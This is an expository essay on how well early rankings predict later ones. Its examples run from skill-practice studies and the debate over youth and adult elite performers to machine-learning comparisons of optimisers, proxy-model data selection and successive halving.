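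Some of the drop could come from people having a good or bad day, because the first and last attempts were a week apart. But practice probably also changed the flight students' order. They had taken the official test about two years earlier on average, and their official scores agreed less and less with their task scores as they practised. On the simpler task, rho fell from 0.70 to 0.57 over the three attempts of the first day, and from 0.58 to 0.48 over the three attempts of the second. Good or bad form that lasts all day cannot explain a fall within the day. Noisier later scores are also an unlikely explanation, since the last few attempts agreed with one another very closely.

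Scores spread out as people practised, and the weakest did not simply catch up. People who started low on the simpler task improved only slightly faster, and on the complex task a person's first score had no clear relationship to their rate of improvement. People who had played more action games tended to improve slightly faster, although Draheim and colleagues had expected those with little gaming experience to gain the most.

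### A hundred days of practice

Six attempts are few compared with the training behind most real skills. In *Genetic associations with learning over 100 days of practice*, Youn, Grotzinger and colleagues (2022) studied 131 adults in Germany who practised nine memory and speed tasks in about 100 daily sessions. Of the adults, 51 were in their twenties or early thirties and 80 were between 65 and 80. The study mainly looked for genetic influences on learning, but the group was too small to give reliable answers about them. Youn and colleagues also correlated people's scores before practice with their scores in every session, which shows how well an early ranking lasted.

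On Alpha Span, a test of working memory, the correlation started at about −0.20 and rose. On Memory Updating, another working-memory test, it started near zero and fell, so that people with low initial scores ended up ahead. It also fell on a test of remembering where objects were and a test of comparing numbers. It stayed roughly constant on the other five tasks.

The memory tasks have a serious problem, however. The researchers used the first test to set each person's level of difficulty, by changing how long the material stayed on the screen or the interval between items. This kept the practice challenging for everyone, but strong and weak starters were not practising the same task. Such a design should produce a low correlation in the first session, and an apparent reversal may only mean that someone was given an easier version.

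The three speed tasks, which required people to compare numbers, words or figures, are better evidence because everyone practised them under the same conditions. In the first session, performance correlated with the initial scores at between 0.40 and 0.80. Afterwards the correlation fell for numbers and stayed about the same for words and figures. The confidence intervals are wide even for these tasks, and Youn and colleagues describe the patterns without claiming to have established them. At most, the study suggests that an early ranking can persist through 100 days of practice on some tasks and weaken on others.

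### Does an early score lose its value?

Henry and Hulin (1987), in *Stability of skilled performance across time*, drew partly on the records of professional baseball players to argue that falling correlations are a general problem for prediction. If the correlation between two performances falls as the time between them grows, a prediction made at the start will get worse as people gain experience. An employer who selects people for their early performance should therefore expect the benefit to shrink over time.

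Ackerman (1989) replied that the conclusion does not follow for ability tests. Early scores on a task may predict late scores poorly, while a separate measure of ability predicts late performance at least as well as it predicts early performance. In Fleishman and Rich's experiment, for example, students' kinaesthetic sensitivity predicted their performance on the last trials better than on the first.

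The Atari results contain another example, though Dunlap and colleagues do not discuss it. The Navy men's late scores on Slalom correlated at 0.28 with their early scores on the same game, but at 0.40 with their early scores on Race Car. The difference was larger for Surround, where late scores correlated at 0.21 with early Surround scores and 0.45 with early Race Car scores. With 18 men, these differences could be due to chance, but they show how Ackerman could be right even where a game's early ranking barely predicts its late one.

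Draheim and colleagues also compared the flight students' scores with the grades that 133 of them later received in introductory flight training. Scores on the simpler tracking task correlated with grades at 0.24 on the first attempt and 0.27 on the sixth. For the complex task, the correlation was 0.09 on both attempts, which is not significantly different from zero. Although the students' ranking had changed by the sixth attempt, it predicted their grades no better than the first ranking did.

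So Henry and Hulin's warning applies most directly when someone wants to know who will be best at the task itself after practice. It matters less when the task is used to predict something else, because a change in people's ranking does not necessarily make the test a worse predictor.

Mixing novices with practised candidates does cause trouble. Draheim and colleagues simulated this 5,000 times, each time picking either the first or the sixth score at random for each flight student. On the simpler task, the correlation with flight grades averaged 0.22, slightly lower than for either the first or the sixth attempt alone. In 95% of the simulations it lay between 0.11 and 0.34, so how useful the test was depended heavily on which candidates had practised.

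Practice can also raise scores on a test so that later scores may no longer measure the same thing as early ones. Another part of the Navy's battery measures spatial ability, and its scores predicted flight training performance before the Navy adopted it in 2013. Candidates then shared shortcuts online, including mathematical tricks that required no spatial reasoning. Within three years the scores no longer correlated with training performance, and most candidates now get at most one question wrong.

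Ackerman also proposed a theory of when differences in people's general mental abilities continue to affect their performance, which Macnamara and Frank summarise in *How do Task Characteristics Affect Learning and Performance?*. According to the theory, if a task's rules stay the same, people come to perform it automatically, and these differences matter less. If the rules keep changing, people have to keep thinking, and the differences remain important.

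In 1994, Ackerman and Woltz asked people whether pairs of words appeared in a table. When the table stayed the same, the correlation between people's perceptual speed and their performance shrank with practice. When the table changed on every trial, the correlation stayed high. But in a 2002 experiment with a simulated air traffic control task, mental abilities predicted performance about equally well whether or not the pilots behaved consistently. Macnamara and Frank suspect that the aircraft's constant movement kept the task demanding in both versions.

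Youn and colleagues describe Ackerman's related distinction between closed tasks, which have an upper limit on performance, and open tasks, which do not. On closed tasks, people tend to converge because the leaders run out of room to improve, while on open tasks the leaders often pull further ahead. Ackerman expects people to become more alike with practice on tasks that depend on fast, accurate movement, but scores on the Navy's tracking tasks spread out, at least over six attempts.

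### When everyone learns at a similar rate

A ranking will hold if people start at different levels but improve at the same rate. Koedinger and colleagues (2023) found nearly this pattern in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, which used records from online courses in mathematics, science and languages. Students differed greatly in what they knew at the start but improved at very similar rates, typically by about 2.5 percentage points in accuracy with each opportunity to practise a skill.

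At that rate, a student who starts at 60% and one who starts at 70% will stay 10 points apart if they practise equally. The first student can catch up with four extra rounds of practice if the second stops practising. The early ranking therefore correctly predicts who will be ahead after equal practice, but it doesn't measure how fast people learn.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why the Navy's flight students changed order even though learning rates in the online courses were similar. The courses taught particular skills with instruction and feedback, and students worked towards mastery of each one. The flight students had to work out for themselves how to handle an unfamiliar device, and some may have found a better technique than others. Similar learning rates can also differ slightly, which is enough to reorder people who start almost level.

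### Testing the limits

Kliegl, Smith and Baltes (1989) thought a first test was a poor basis for comparing younger and older adults. Older people might do worse because their memory was weaker, or because they were less used to that kind of task and would do much better with some training. The researchers therefore used a method called testing the limits, training everyone to near their best performance before comparing the groups.

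Both age groups learned the method of loci, a memory technique in which a person imagines each word on a list at a different place along a familiar route. After training, both groups recalled several times as many words in order as they had at the start. But the training widened the gap between the groups so much that their scores barely overlapped. If unfamiliarity had been the main reason for the older adults' lower scores, the training should have narrowed the gap.

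The first test put the age groups in the right order, as it had with the sailors and flight students, but it understated the difference between them. Practice widened the gap between the age groups, whereas it had narrowed the gap between the Navy groups. An evaluator who sees only the first scores can't tell whether practice will widen or narrow a gap.

People can take a long time to reach their limits. Draheim and colleagues had expected six attempts to bring people close to their best on the tracking tasks. From learning curves fitted to the results, they estimated that the average person had made only 62% of their possible improvement by then and would need about 16 attempts to make 90% of it. They regard these figures as rough because it is hard to estimate where a learning curve will level off while it is still rising.

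## Young stars and adult champions

Laboratory studies of practice last days or months, but an athlete or scientist may need decades to reach their best. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed evidence on such careers, using 19 datasets that include 34,839 adults at the top of their fields internationally, among them Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, chess players and opera composers. They concluded that, in most of the fields they could check, those who excel when young and those who excel at their peak are about 90% different people.

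This figure measures how little two groups, young stars and adult champions, overlap. Sport for Life's headline, *90% of Elite Youth Performers Never Become Elite Adults*, wrongly presents it as the failure rate of young stars.

### How the 90% is calculated

The sports figures come from an earlier meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies and covered more than 50,000 athletes in Olympic sports. Some of the studies started with successful juniors, who were in their teens, and examined their later results as seniors. Others started with successful seniors, who compete in the open-age category and are mostly in their twenties and thirties, and examined their earlier results as juniors. Of the juniors who had competed internationally, 82% did not reach that level as seniors, and 72% of the international seniors had not reached it as juniors.

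Of every 100 international juniors, 18 go on to compete internationally as seniors. These 18 make up 28% of international seniors, so there are about 64 seniors, 46 of whom did not compete internationally as juniors. The two groups together contain 146 people, of whom 18 (12%) belong to both and the other 88% are the "different individuals".

Güllich and colleagues give an equation that does the same calculation. If $f$ is the share of early stars who later reach the top, and $b$ is the share of later stars who were early stars, then

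$$\text{overlap} = \frac{f}{1+\frac{1-b}{b}\,f} = \frac{0.18}{1+\frac{0.72}{0.28}\times 0.18} \approx 0.123.$$

They report an overlap of 13%, and rounding in the published percentages could explain the small difference.

This measure gives a lower number than either share on its own. If half the juniors succeeded and half the seniors were former young stars, the overlap would be a third, and the groups would be "67% different".

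The overlap also depends on the sizes of the groups. Children in the top 1% on cognitive tests and adults with salaries in the top 5% are 99% different, according to the review. But if both groups come from the same population, they have to be at least 80% different, because even if all of those children became high earners, they would make up only a fifth of that group. Salary is also a loose measure of the ability that the children's tests assessed.

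The chess comparison is more like the sport comparison because it uses the same game and the same kind of ranking at both ages. The world's ten best players under 14 and the ten best adults are also nearly 90% different people, though this figure is based on 77 young players and 26 adults.

### An informative ranking that misses most champions

Suppose the 100 international juniors belong to a population of 10,000 young athletes. Eighteen of the 100 reach the top as adults, and so do 46 of the other 9,900. Each early star has an 18% chance of succeeding and each of the others has just under 0.5%, so an early star is about 39 times as likely to succeed. Most adult champions still come from the larger group, because it has 99 times as many people.

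The table compares the reported overlap with what a useless early ranking and a perfect one would produce in the same population.

| Early ranking | Early stars who reach the top | Overlap | "Different individuals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to adult success | 0.6 on average | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| As reported in sport | 18 | 12% | 88% |
| Perfect | 64 | 64% | 36% |

Even the perfect ranking leaves 36% different, because there are fewer places at the top for seniors than for juniors.

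A fairly strong correlation can produce an overlap as small as the one in sport, because looking only at the extreme top of a ranking makes moderate changes in order look like an almost complete turnover. If early and adult performance follow a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7, about 18 of the 100 early stars would reach the top as adults. That correlation is similar to the rank correlation of 0.68 between the Navy flight students' first and sixth attempts at the simpler tracking task.

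Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that early stars have much better chances. Using samples from countries with known numbers of athletes, they write that international juniors are 49 times as likely as everyone else to become international seniors. But the 49 is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups and is higher than the ratio of their chances. In the invented population, the odds ratio is 47, while the early stars' chance is 39 times as high as everyone else's.

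Güllich and colleagues nevertheless advise against selecting young people for elite programmes by top early performance, since this misses most future champions. Whether that advice is right depends on the alternative. A programme with 100 places that admitted the early stars would get 18 of the 64 future champions, while one that admitted people at random would usually get one or none. Güllich and colleagues suggest choosing young people who are above average but not at the top, and who also practise other disciplines. To do better in this population, that rule would have to fill the 100 places with more than 18 future champions. Studies that compare only successful adults cannot show that it would, because they leave out everyone who had the same childhood and did not succeed.

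We also can't infer from the overlap what each child could have achieved with equal training. Elite programmes typically pick the best juniors and give them more intensive coaching, which may help them stay ahead. Others may have fallen behind for lack of support. A laboratory study can give everyone the same number of attempts, but in careers both the person and the amount of effort vary.

### Slower starters among the very best

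Güllich and colleagues' second claim is about people who all reached a high level. They compared 508 world-class athletes with 420 who were among the best in their own country but not the world. On average, the world-class athletes had performed worse in their early years. In physics and chemistry, 330 Nobel laureates had a lower citation ranking early on than 1,595 nominees who did not win. Chess players ranked in the world's top three had peak Elo ratings 48 points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but their ratings at age 14 had been 62 points lower.

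World-class athletes reached their first national and international championships moderately later than national-class athletes, by about 0.43 standard deviations. If we picked one athlete from each group at random, the world-class athlete would have reached these championships later about 62% of the time.

Güllich and colleagues report that among young people, and among adults below the top level, those who do better early generally do better later. The negative correlation appears only when the comparison is restricted to the highest adult levels, and critics argue that the restriction itself could have created it.

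Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raised the possibility soon after the review appeared, asking whether it was "conditioning on a collider", which is something that two other things both influence. The post gave the example of short basketball players, who seem to do well in the NBA, the top American league. Height and skill both help a player get into the league, so the short players who get in tend to be unusually skilled. Anyone who looked only at NBA players could conclude that height hardly matters. Healthcare Economist's *what is collider bias* (2022) explains that this distortion, also known as Berkson's paradox, can create a negative relationship between two unrelated things.

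Michel Nivard made the argument in a preprint, *Negative associations between early and adult performance arise from collider selection bias*. According to Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), he accepts that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and calls the negative slope among elite performers "the mechanical consequence of selection". In his simulations, the relationship turns negative when both early and adult performance affect who gets into the elite sample.

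That condition matters because selecting people only by their adult performance usually isn't enough to turn the correlation negative. If average early performance rises steadily with adult performance, it still rises within any range of adult performance, though leaving out the weaker adults can shrink the correlation.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a sport has 1,000 juniors, and sports bodies keep funding the former young stars while most late developers drop out unless they become world-class.

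| | Early stars | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 100 | 900 |
| World-class as adults | 20 | 36 |
| Good enough to be national-class | 30 | 84 |
| National-class and still competing | 30 | 24 |

Among all 1,000 juniors, 20% of the early stars and 4% of the others become world-class. Among those who become at least national-class, the gap narrows to 40% of the early stars against 30% of the others. Among the members of that group who are still competing, 40% of the early stars (20 of 50) are world-class, compared with 60% of the others (36 of 60). The others look better here because most of those who were national-class but not world-class have left. Early success raised every junior's chances of becoming world-class in this sport, but a researcher who studied only the active elite would find that it lowered them.

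Something similar could have happened in the athletics and Nobel samples. An early reputation may keep a national-class athlete in a squad or help a scientist get nominated. This is less likely in chess, where a player's rating determines their place in the world's top ten. But the chess comparison includes only 15 players from the top three and 9 from the places below, so a few unusual careers could account for the result.

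Güllich and colleagues rejected two other statistical explanations, restriction of range (top performers differ too little for a correlation to show) and regression to the mean (extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones), because neither would explain why the relationship turns negative. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a narrow range merely weakened a positive correlation. It does not address selection that also depends on early performance, which can turn a positive correlation negative.

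*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on expertise research in general, supports the critics with simulations and long-term records from chess and athletics. It reports that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of an early advantage, and that the result depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. Selection is therefore a credible explanation for the pattern, but the preprint does not establish how much of the negative correlation in each of the review's datasets came from it.

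The criticism does not apply to the overlap figures, which include early stars who failed as well as those who succeeded. In its advice to parents, Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026) accepts that few young stars become adult stars, but warns that a negative correlation within a sample of only elite athletes does not support the claim that early success hurts a child.

### If the reversal is real

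Early advantages could also help most people while making them less likely to reach the very highest level. Suppose that adult scores follow a bell curve, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for people who specialised early, and an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for people who tried several disciplines as children. Then 16% of the specialists and 9% of the others would score above 2, but only 0.14% of the specialists would score above 4, compared with 0.38% of the others. This reversal would occur even without any bias in the sample.

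Güllich and colleagues found that the slower starters had broader experience. World-class athletes had practised two other sports over nine years on average, and had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes had. Nobel laureates had studied or worked in more fields than winners of national awards. These comparisons also involve only successful adults, so the same doubts about selection apply.

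The researchers offer three hypotheses for how broad experience might help, which RPTU's *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, an announcement from Güllich's university, describes as being "for discussion":

- The search-and-match hypothesis is that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them.
- The enhanced-learning-capital hypothesis is that varied experience makes people better at learning, which helps them keep improving later.
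- The limited-risks hypothesis is that people who don't concentrate on one discipline early are less likely to burn out, get injured or become stuck in something they no longer enjoy.

Under each hypothesis, late developers would have a larger elicitation gap than early specialists, but for a different reason. The search-and-match hypothesis predicts that people who switch to a better-suited sport will gain most, while the limited-risks hypothesis predicts that much of the advantage will come from fewer injuries and fewer people giving up. A study that followed everyone who took up a sport, including those who dropped out, could test these predictions without the selection problem.

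## Training methods compared in untuned, unfinished or small runs

To choose between optimisers (the rules that update a model's weights during training) or between collections of training text, machine learning researchers can train the same model many times and change one thing each time. Full-size runs are expensive, so researchers usually decide from cheaper ones, which may use untuned settings, stop before the end or train a much smaller model. Any of these shortcuts can lower one candidate's score more than another's.

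### Optimisers and untuned baselines

The most important setting of an optimiser is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The standard optimiser for language models has long been AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Many newer optimisers were claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but few developers of large models had adopted them when Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested the claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. One exception was the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which used a version of an optimiser called Muon to train its model Kimi K2.

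Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters (weights). They also varied the amount of training text, mostly between one and eight times the Chinchilla ratio, a common yardstick of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They scored each model by its loss on held-out text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. They then converted each loss into a speed-up by estimating how much text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. A speed-up of 1.4 means that AdamW would need 40% more text.

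The older claims often compared new optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several studies had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. When Wen and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model and changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW became up to twice as fast. A new optimiser with well-chosen settings could therefore have appeared twice as fast as AdamW without being any better.

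Giving every optimiser the same settings doesn't solve the problem. Weight decay, for example, is a setting that pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each step. The best value was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimiser that uses less memory. Another optimiser, Kron, beat AdamW only with a weight decay of about 0.5. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimiser separately, in three phases:

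1. **Every setting on small runs.** They started from settings close to those in each optimiser's original paper. They then changed one setting at a time, tried every value on a fixed list and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing helped, for six combinations of model size and amount of text.
2. **Only the sensitive settings on larger runs.** Most settings either made little difference or had the same best value at every size. For six more combinations, the researchers retuned only the others.
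3. **Predicted settings for the largest models.** They fitted a formula to the first twelve combinations and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

In one search for AdamW settings, a longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch of text per step reduced the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. A search that changes one setting at a time can miss settings that help only in combination, so even these results are scores reached with a stated procedure and may not be the best possible.

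The table compares some of the claimed speed-ups with what Wen and colleagues found against a tuned AdamW.

| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up | Models up to 520 million | 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | 1.4 | 1.3 to 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| Muon | 2 | 1.3 to 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | under 1.2 | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | not significant | not tested |

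The figure for Mars and Cautious AdamW is an average over the optimisers that, like AdamW, treat each weight separately. Soap and Muon work on whole matrices of weights, and optimisers of this type were consistently the fastest on the smaller models. The most accurate claim was the one for Soap, which came from one of the few earlier studies that had tuned AdamW independently.

So the earlier comparisons often correctly ranked a new optimiser above AdamW on small models, but they exaggerated its lead. At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining lead made no difference to performance on other tests. With the most training text, AdamW averaged 67.15% over ten tests and Muon 66.98%. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the basic amount of text, though that is well beyond the sizes they tested.

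The ranking of the new optimisers also depended on the amount of training text. Muon was best at one to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. At sixteen times, Soap also beat Muon on a 300-million-parameter model. A developer who compared them on short runs would have chosen Muon, even for a final run long enough to favour Soap.

Semenov and colleagues, working at the same time as Wen and colleagues, also made a careful comparison but reached a different ranking, in which Mars and another optimiser, AdEMAMix, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches make each update noisier, which favours Mars and AdEMAMix because both average out noise. This is only an initial explanation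 of another team's result, but if it is right, each ranking may be correct for the hardware and batch size used.

Researchers had found weak baselines in other parts of machine learning years earlier. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) tuned the LSTM, a neural network design from the 1990s, and found that it predicted text better than several newer designs. Lucic and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images. They found that most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and repeated attempts, and that none was consistently better than the 2014 original. Wen and colleagues review later studies of optimisers with similar results. Schmidt and colleagues (2021) showed that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speed-ups, and Kaddour and colleagues (2023) found that a tuned AdamW remained competitive. But some differences remain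 after tuning. AlgoPerf, a competition between training methods, also found that matrix-based optimisers were faster than AdamW.

### How learning-rate decay can reverse the order

Even well-tuned optimisers can be ranked in the wrong order if the comparison stops before training ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero late in a run, a step called learning-rate decay. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times during this decay. Kaddour and colleagues had earlier seen the order change during decay in older types of language model.

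A common way to explain the effect of decay is to picture the loss as a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Training should move the weights down the slope of the valley floor.

1. Each update comes from a small batch of text, so its direction is partly random.
2. While the learning rate is high, the weights move quickly along the valley, but the random part of each update also throws them up the sides. The measured loss therefore has two parts, one for their position along the valley and one for their height above the floor.
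3. As the learning rate falls, the random movements shrink and the weights settle towards the floor. The second part of the loss disappears.
4. The optimiser whose weights were highest above the floor gains most from this. If its weights were also further along the valley, it can take the lead.

The invented losses below show how this could happen with two optimisers, P and Q. In each sum, the first number is the loss from the position along the valley and the second is the loss from the height above the floor, which is proportional to the learning rate.

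| Learning rate | P | Q | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.00 + 0.10 = 3.10 | 2.95 + 0.20 = 3.15 | P |
| Half | 2.97 + 0.05 = 3.02 | 2.92 + 0.10 = 3.02 | tie |
| Near zero | 2.95 + 0.00 = 2.95 | 2.90 + 0.00 = 2.90 | Q |

From the first row to the last, P improves by 0.15 and Q by 0.25. Q finishes 0.05 ahead, so it started 0.05 behind. Anyone who stopped both runs before the decay would have chosen P.

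The valley is a general picture of learning-rate decay, and the optimiser experiments do not show that it explains each crossing. Other settings can also make early results misleading. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, changing only the weight decay made the loss fall faster at first but later level off.

Wen and colleagues advise comparing optimisers only at the end of training. Giving each optimiser a short but complete run, with its own learning-rate decay, takes less compute and avoids comparing unsettled weights. But the winner of a short run can still lose a longer one, as Muon's early lead over Soap shows.

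### Small models used to choose training data

Developers also use small training runs to choose the text for a large model. They can filter out low-quality web pages, remove duplicates more or less strictly, and mix sources such as encyclopaedias and computer code in different proportions. Each combination of these choices is a data recipe. A team typically trains a small model, often called a pilot or proxy model, on each recipe, then trains the large model on the recipe whose small model performed best.

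*DataDecide* tested how often small runs rank recipes correctly. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 recipes. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the text, for a total of 1,050 models. For the late ranking, they ordered the recipes by the 1-billion-parameter models' average score on ten multiple-choice tests over the three seeds.

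Pilots with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of pairs of recipes correctly, getting about 60 of the 300 pairs among 25 recipes wrong. Based on the published model sizes and amounts of text, each pilot needed only about 2% of the computation of a 1-billion-parameter run. Larger pilots were more accurate, with accuracy rising by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in computation.

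Some of the errors are unavoidable. Even at 1 billion parameters, when only the random seed changed, some recipes' scores had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests. If two recipes' scores differ by less than that, you can't reliably predict from a pilot which will do better.

How large a pilot must be also depends on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, pilots ranked the recipes well with about 100,000 times less computation than the full run. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, required far larger pilots. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only unfinished 1-billion-parameter runs ranked the recipes noticeably better than chance.

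Scoring small pilots by the probability they gave the correct answer, rather than by ordinary accuracy, often made them better at predicting the winner. On two programming tests that were too hard for the small models, it raised the share of pairs in the right order from about chance to 80%. On five tests or groups of tests, including those two, it put over 80% of pairs in the right order with 0.01% of the full run's computation, about as much as a complete run with 10 million parameters uses. Once pilots used at least a tenth of the full run's computation, ordinary accuracy usually predicted the winner better.

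The researchers also tried to predict from trends which recipes would overtake others at larger sizes. They trained models of several sizes on each recipe, fitted a curve to the results and extended it to 1 billion parameters. None of the eight versions of this method made better decisions for the same computation than ranking the recipes at one size. The fitted trends often crossed, but real crossings were hard to distinguish from random variation.

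Stopping early did less harm here than it does in comparisons of optimisers. An unfinished run of a larger pilot model ranked the recipes as well as a finished run of a smaller one that used the same amount of computation. One likely reason is that models of the same size all used the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule, so the remaining learning-rate decay would have helped them all by similar amounts.

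A ranking can also be stable and still favour the wrong data. Kytöniemi and colleagues trained models on four collections of Finnish text to help select tests. The model trained on text machine-translated from English scored higher than any trained on text written by Finns. Most of the tests were also translated, so that model may have benefited from similarities in style. A longer run would not remove such an advantage, because it comes from the tests.

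### Small changes of settings can reverse the choice

*DataDecide* used the same settings for every recipe at each model size, in both the early and late rankings. In practice, the team that trains the large model tunes its settings to the chosen text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that recipes should be judged by their results after tuning. A pilot that gives every recipe the same settings favours whichever recipe those settings happen to suit, even though it looks fair.

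Researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a widely used collection of web text, and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. They tried two similar learning rates, both reasonable choices, and repeated each run with three seeds. The original collection won at the lower rate and the stricter version won at the slightly higher one, both on held-out text and on the average of five tests.

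A larger experiment compared 23 recipes in more than 20,000 training runs. The late ranking came from larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, whose settings the researchers tuned separately for each recipe. With a standard learning rate, the rankings from three kinds of small model each had a Spearman's rho below 0.75 with the late ranking from one of these larger models. With learning rates below 0.0001, rho rose above 0.92 for all three. The researchers recommend a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically 0.000001 to 0.00001 for language models.

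These results are closer to those of *DataDecide* than they first appear. If scores follow a bell curve, a rho of 0.75 means about 78% of pairs are in the right order, nearly the 80% that *DataDecide* describes as a strong baseline. A rho of 0.92 corresponds to about 88%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different recipes and measures, but both suggest that an ordinary pilot gets about one pair in five wrong.

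Because of those errors, a team that took only the top few recipes from a standard pilot and tuned a large model on each could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe's. This gap was much smaller when the pilot used the lower learning rates.

Wang and colleagues explain why the learning rate affects the ranking by looking at a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on held-out text by approximately

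$$\Delta \approx -\eta a + \frac{\eta^2}{2}c.$$

Here $a$ measures how well the step's direction matches the direction that would reduce the held-out loss, and $c$ measures how sharply that loss curves upwards along the step. If it curves sharply, a long step can overshoot. At a tiny learning rate, $\eta^2$ is negligible, so only $a$ matters, but at a higher rate $c$ can determine the ranking.

Suppose that recipe A has $a = 1.0$ and $c = 6$, and recipe B has $a = 0.9$ and $c = 2$. These are the reductions in loss from one step:

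| Learning rate | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0097 | 0.0089 |
| 0.05 | 0.0425 | 0.0425 |
| 0.10 | 0.0700 | 0.0800 |

A is better below a learning rate of 0.05 and B is better above it. If the usual rate is close to 0.05, a small adjustment is enough to change which method does better.

This explains why the ranking changes, but not why the ranking at the tiny learning rate should be the right one. In this example that ranking would be wrong, because if each recipe used its own best learning rate, one step would reduce the loss by 0.20 for B and 0.08 for A.

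Wang and colleagues also argue that $a$ reflects how similar the training text is to the held-out text, and they expect this similarity to limit how good a recipe can become after tuning. They prove a further result for random-feature models, which are simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. If such a network is wide enough and its learning rate is small enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as in an infinitely wide network. The researchers treat the infinitely wide network as a stand-in for a large, well-tuned model.

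Real language models are more complicated than that, so the experiments are the stronger evidence. Across the 23 recipes, a small model's loss at a tiny learning rate closely tracked its best loss after extensive tuning. When both small and large models used tiny rates, the rankings of the recipes were almost identical at the two sizes. The experiments covered models of up to 1 billion parameters that went through their training text only once, and Wang and colleagues leave repeated text for later work.

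A model trained with such a low learning rate learns much less than usual in the same number of steps. Its score is therefore further from the attainable score than an ordinary pilot run's, but scores from such models rank the recipes more accurately. So bringing early scores closer to late ones is not always the best way to improve a ranking.

### Successive halving and the slow starter

Researchers with many candidates often don't train them all to the end. Successive halving gives every candidate a small budget, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for the rest and repeats until one is left. The budget can be training time or, as in the invented example below, the number of training examples. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the procedure never measures those in brackets.

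| Method | 100 examples | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 74 | 77 | (79) |
| B | 68 | 73 | 78 | 81 |
| C | 66 | 70 | (73) | (75) |
| D | 64 | 69 | (72) | (74) |
| E | 62 | (68) | (74) | (78) |
| F | 60 | (63) | (66) | (68) |
| G | 55 | (64) | (76) | (86) |
| H | 52 | (56) | (60) | (63) |

After 100 examples, the procedure keeps A, B, C and D. After 200 it keeps A and B, and after 400 it keeps only B, which finishes with 81%. If each method starts afresh in every round, the procedure uses 3,200 training examples, half of the 6,400 needed to train all eight methods fully. But G would have scored 86%, so the regret is 5 points. G ranked seventh of eight in the first round, so the procedure dropped it before measuring how fast it was improving.

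Making the first cut later would keep G but use more examples. With 400 examples in the first round, G ranks third and reaches the final four. But training all eight methods on 400 examples and four of them on 800 uses 6,400 examples, as many as training all eight on 800. Keeping only the top three would still find G and would use an eighth fewer examples.

Two learning curves can cross even when both have ordinary shapes. In a review of learning curves, Viering and Loog (2021) illustrate this with one method that makes fewer errors at first and another that overtakes it given enough data. Simple methods often do well with few examples because they have little to learn. More flexible methods need more examples but can eventually capture patterns that simple ones miss.

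In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how often learning curves cross and how much harm the crossings do. Their database contains learning curves for 28 standard methods on 265 datasets, mostly tables of the kind found in business or medicine. For every pair of methods, they calculated how often the one that led with 16 training examples had fallen behind by the end of the curve, and the rate varied greatly between pairs. They then picked five methods whose curves rarely cross and five whose curves often do, and ran successive halving on each group, using 72 carefully chosen datasets.

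When the curves rarely crossed, successive halving almost always found the best or second-best method. When they often crossed and the procedure began with 16 examples, it missed both of the top two about 80% of the time, which is worse than the 60% expected from picking one of the five methods at random. This is an extreme case, because Yan and colleagues chose this group for how often its curves crossed, and 16 examples is a tiny training set. When the first round used 59 examples, the results improved and the difference between the groups narrowed.

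About 14% of the curves also had odd shapes that can make a short test misleading. Performance either got significantly worse at some point as data increased or departed from the usual pattern of diminishing returns. The current release, *Learning Curves Database 1.1*, adds newer methods such as CatBoost and TabPFN and reports a share of about 15%. Neither figure measures how often curves cross.

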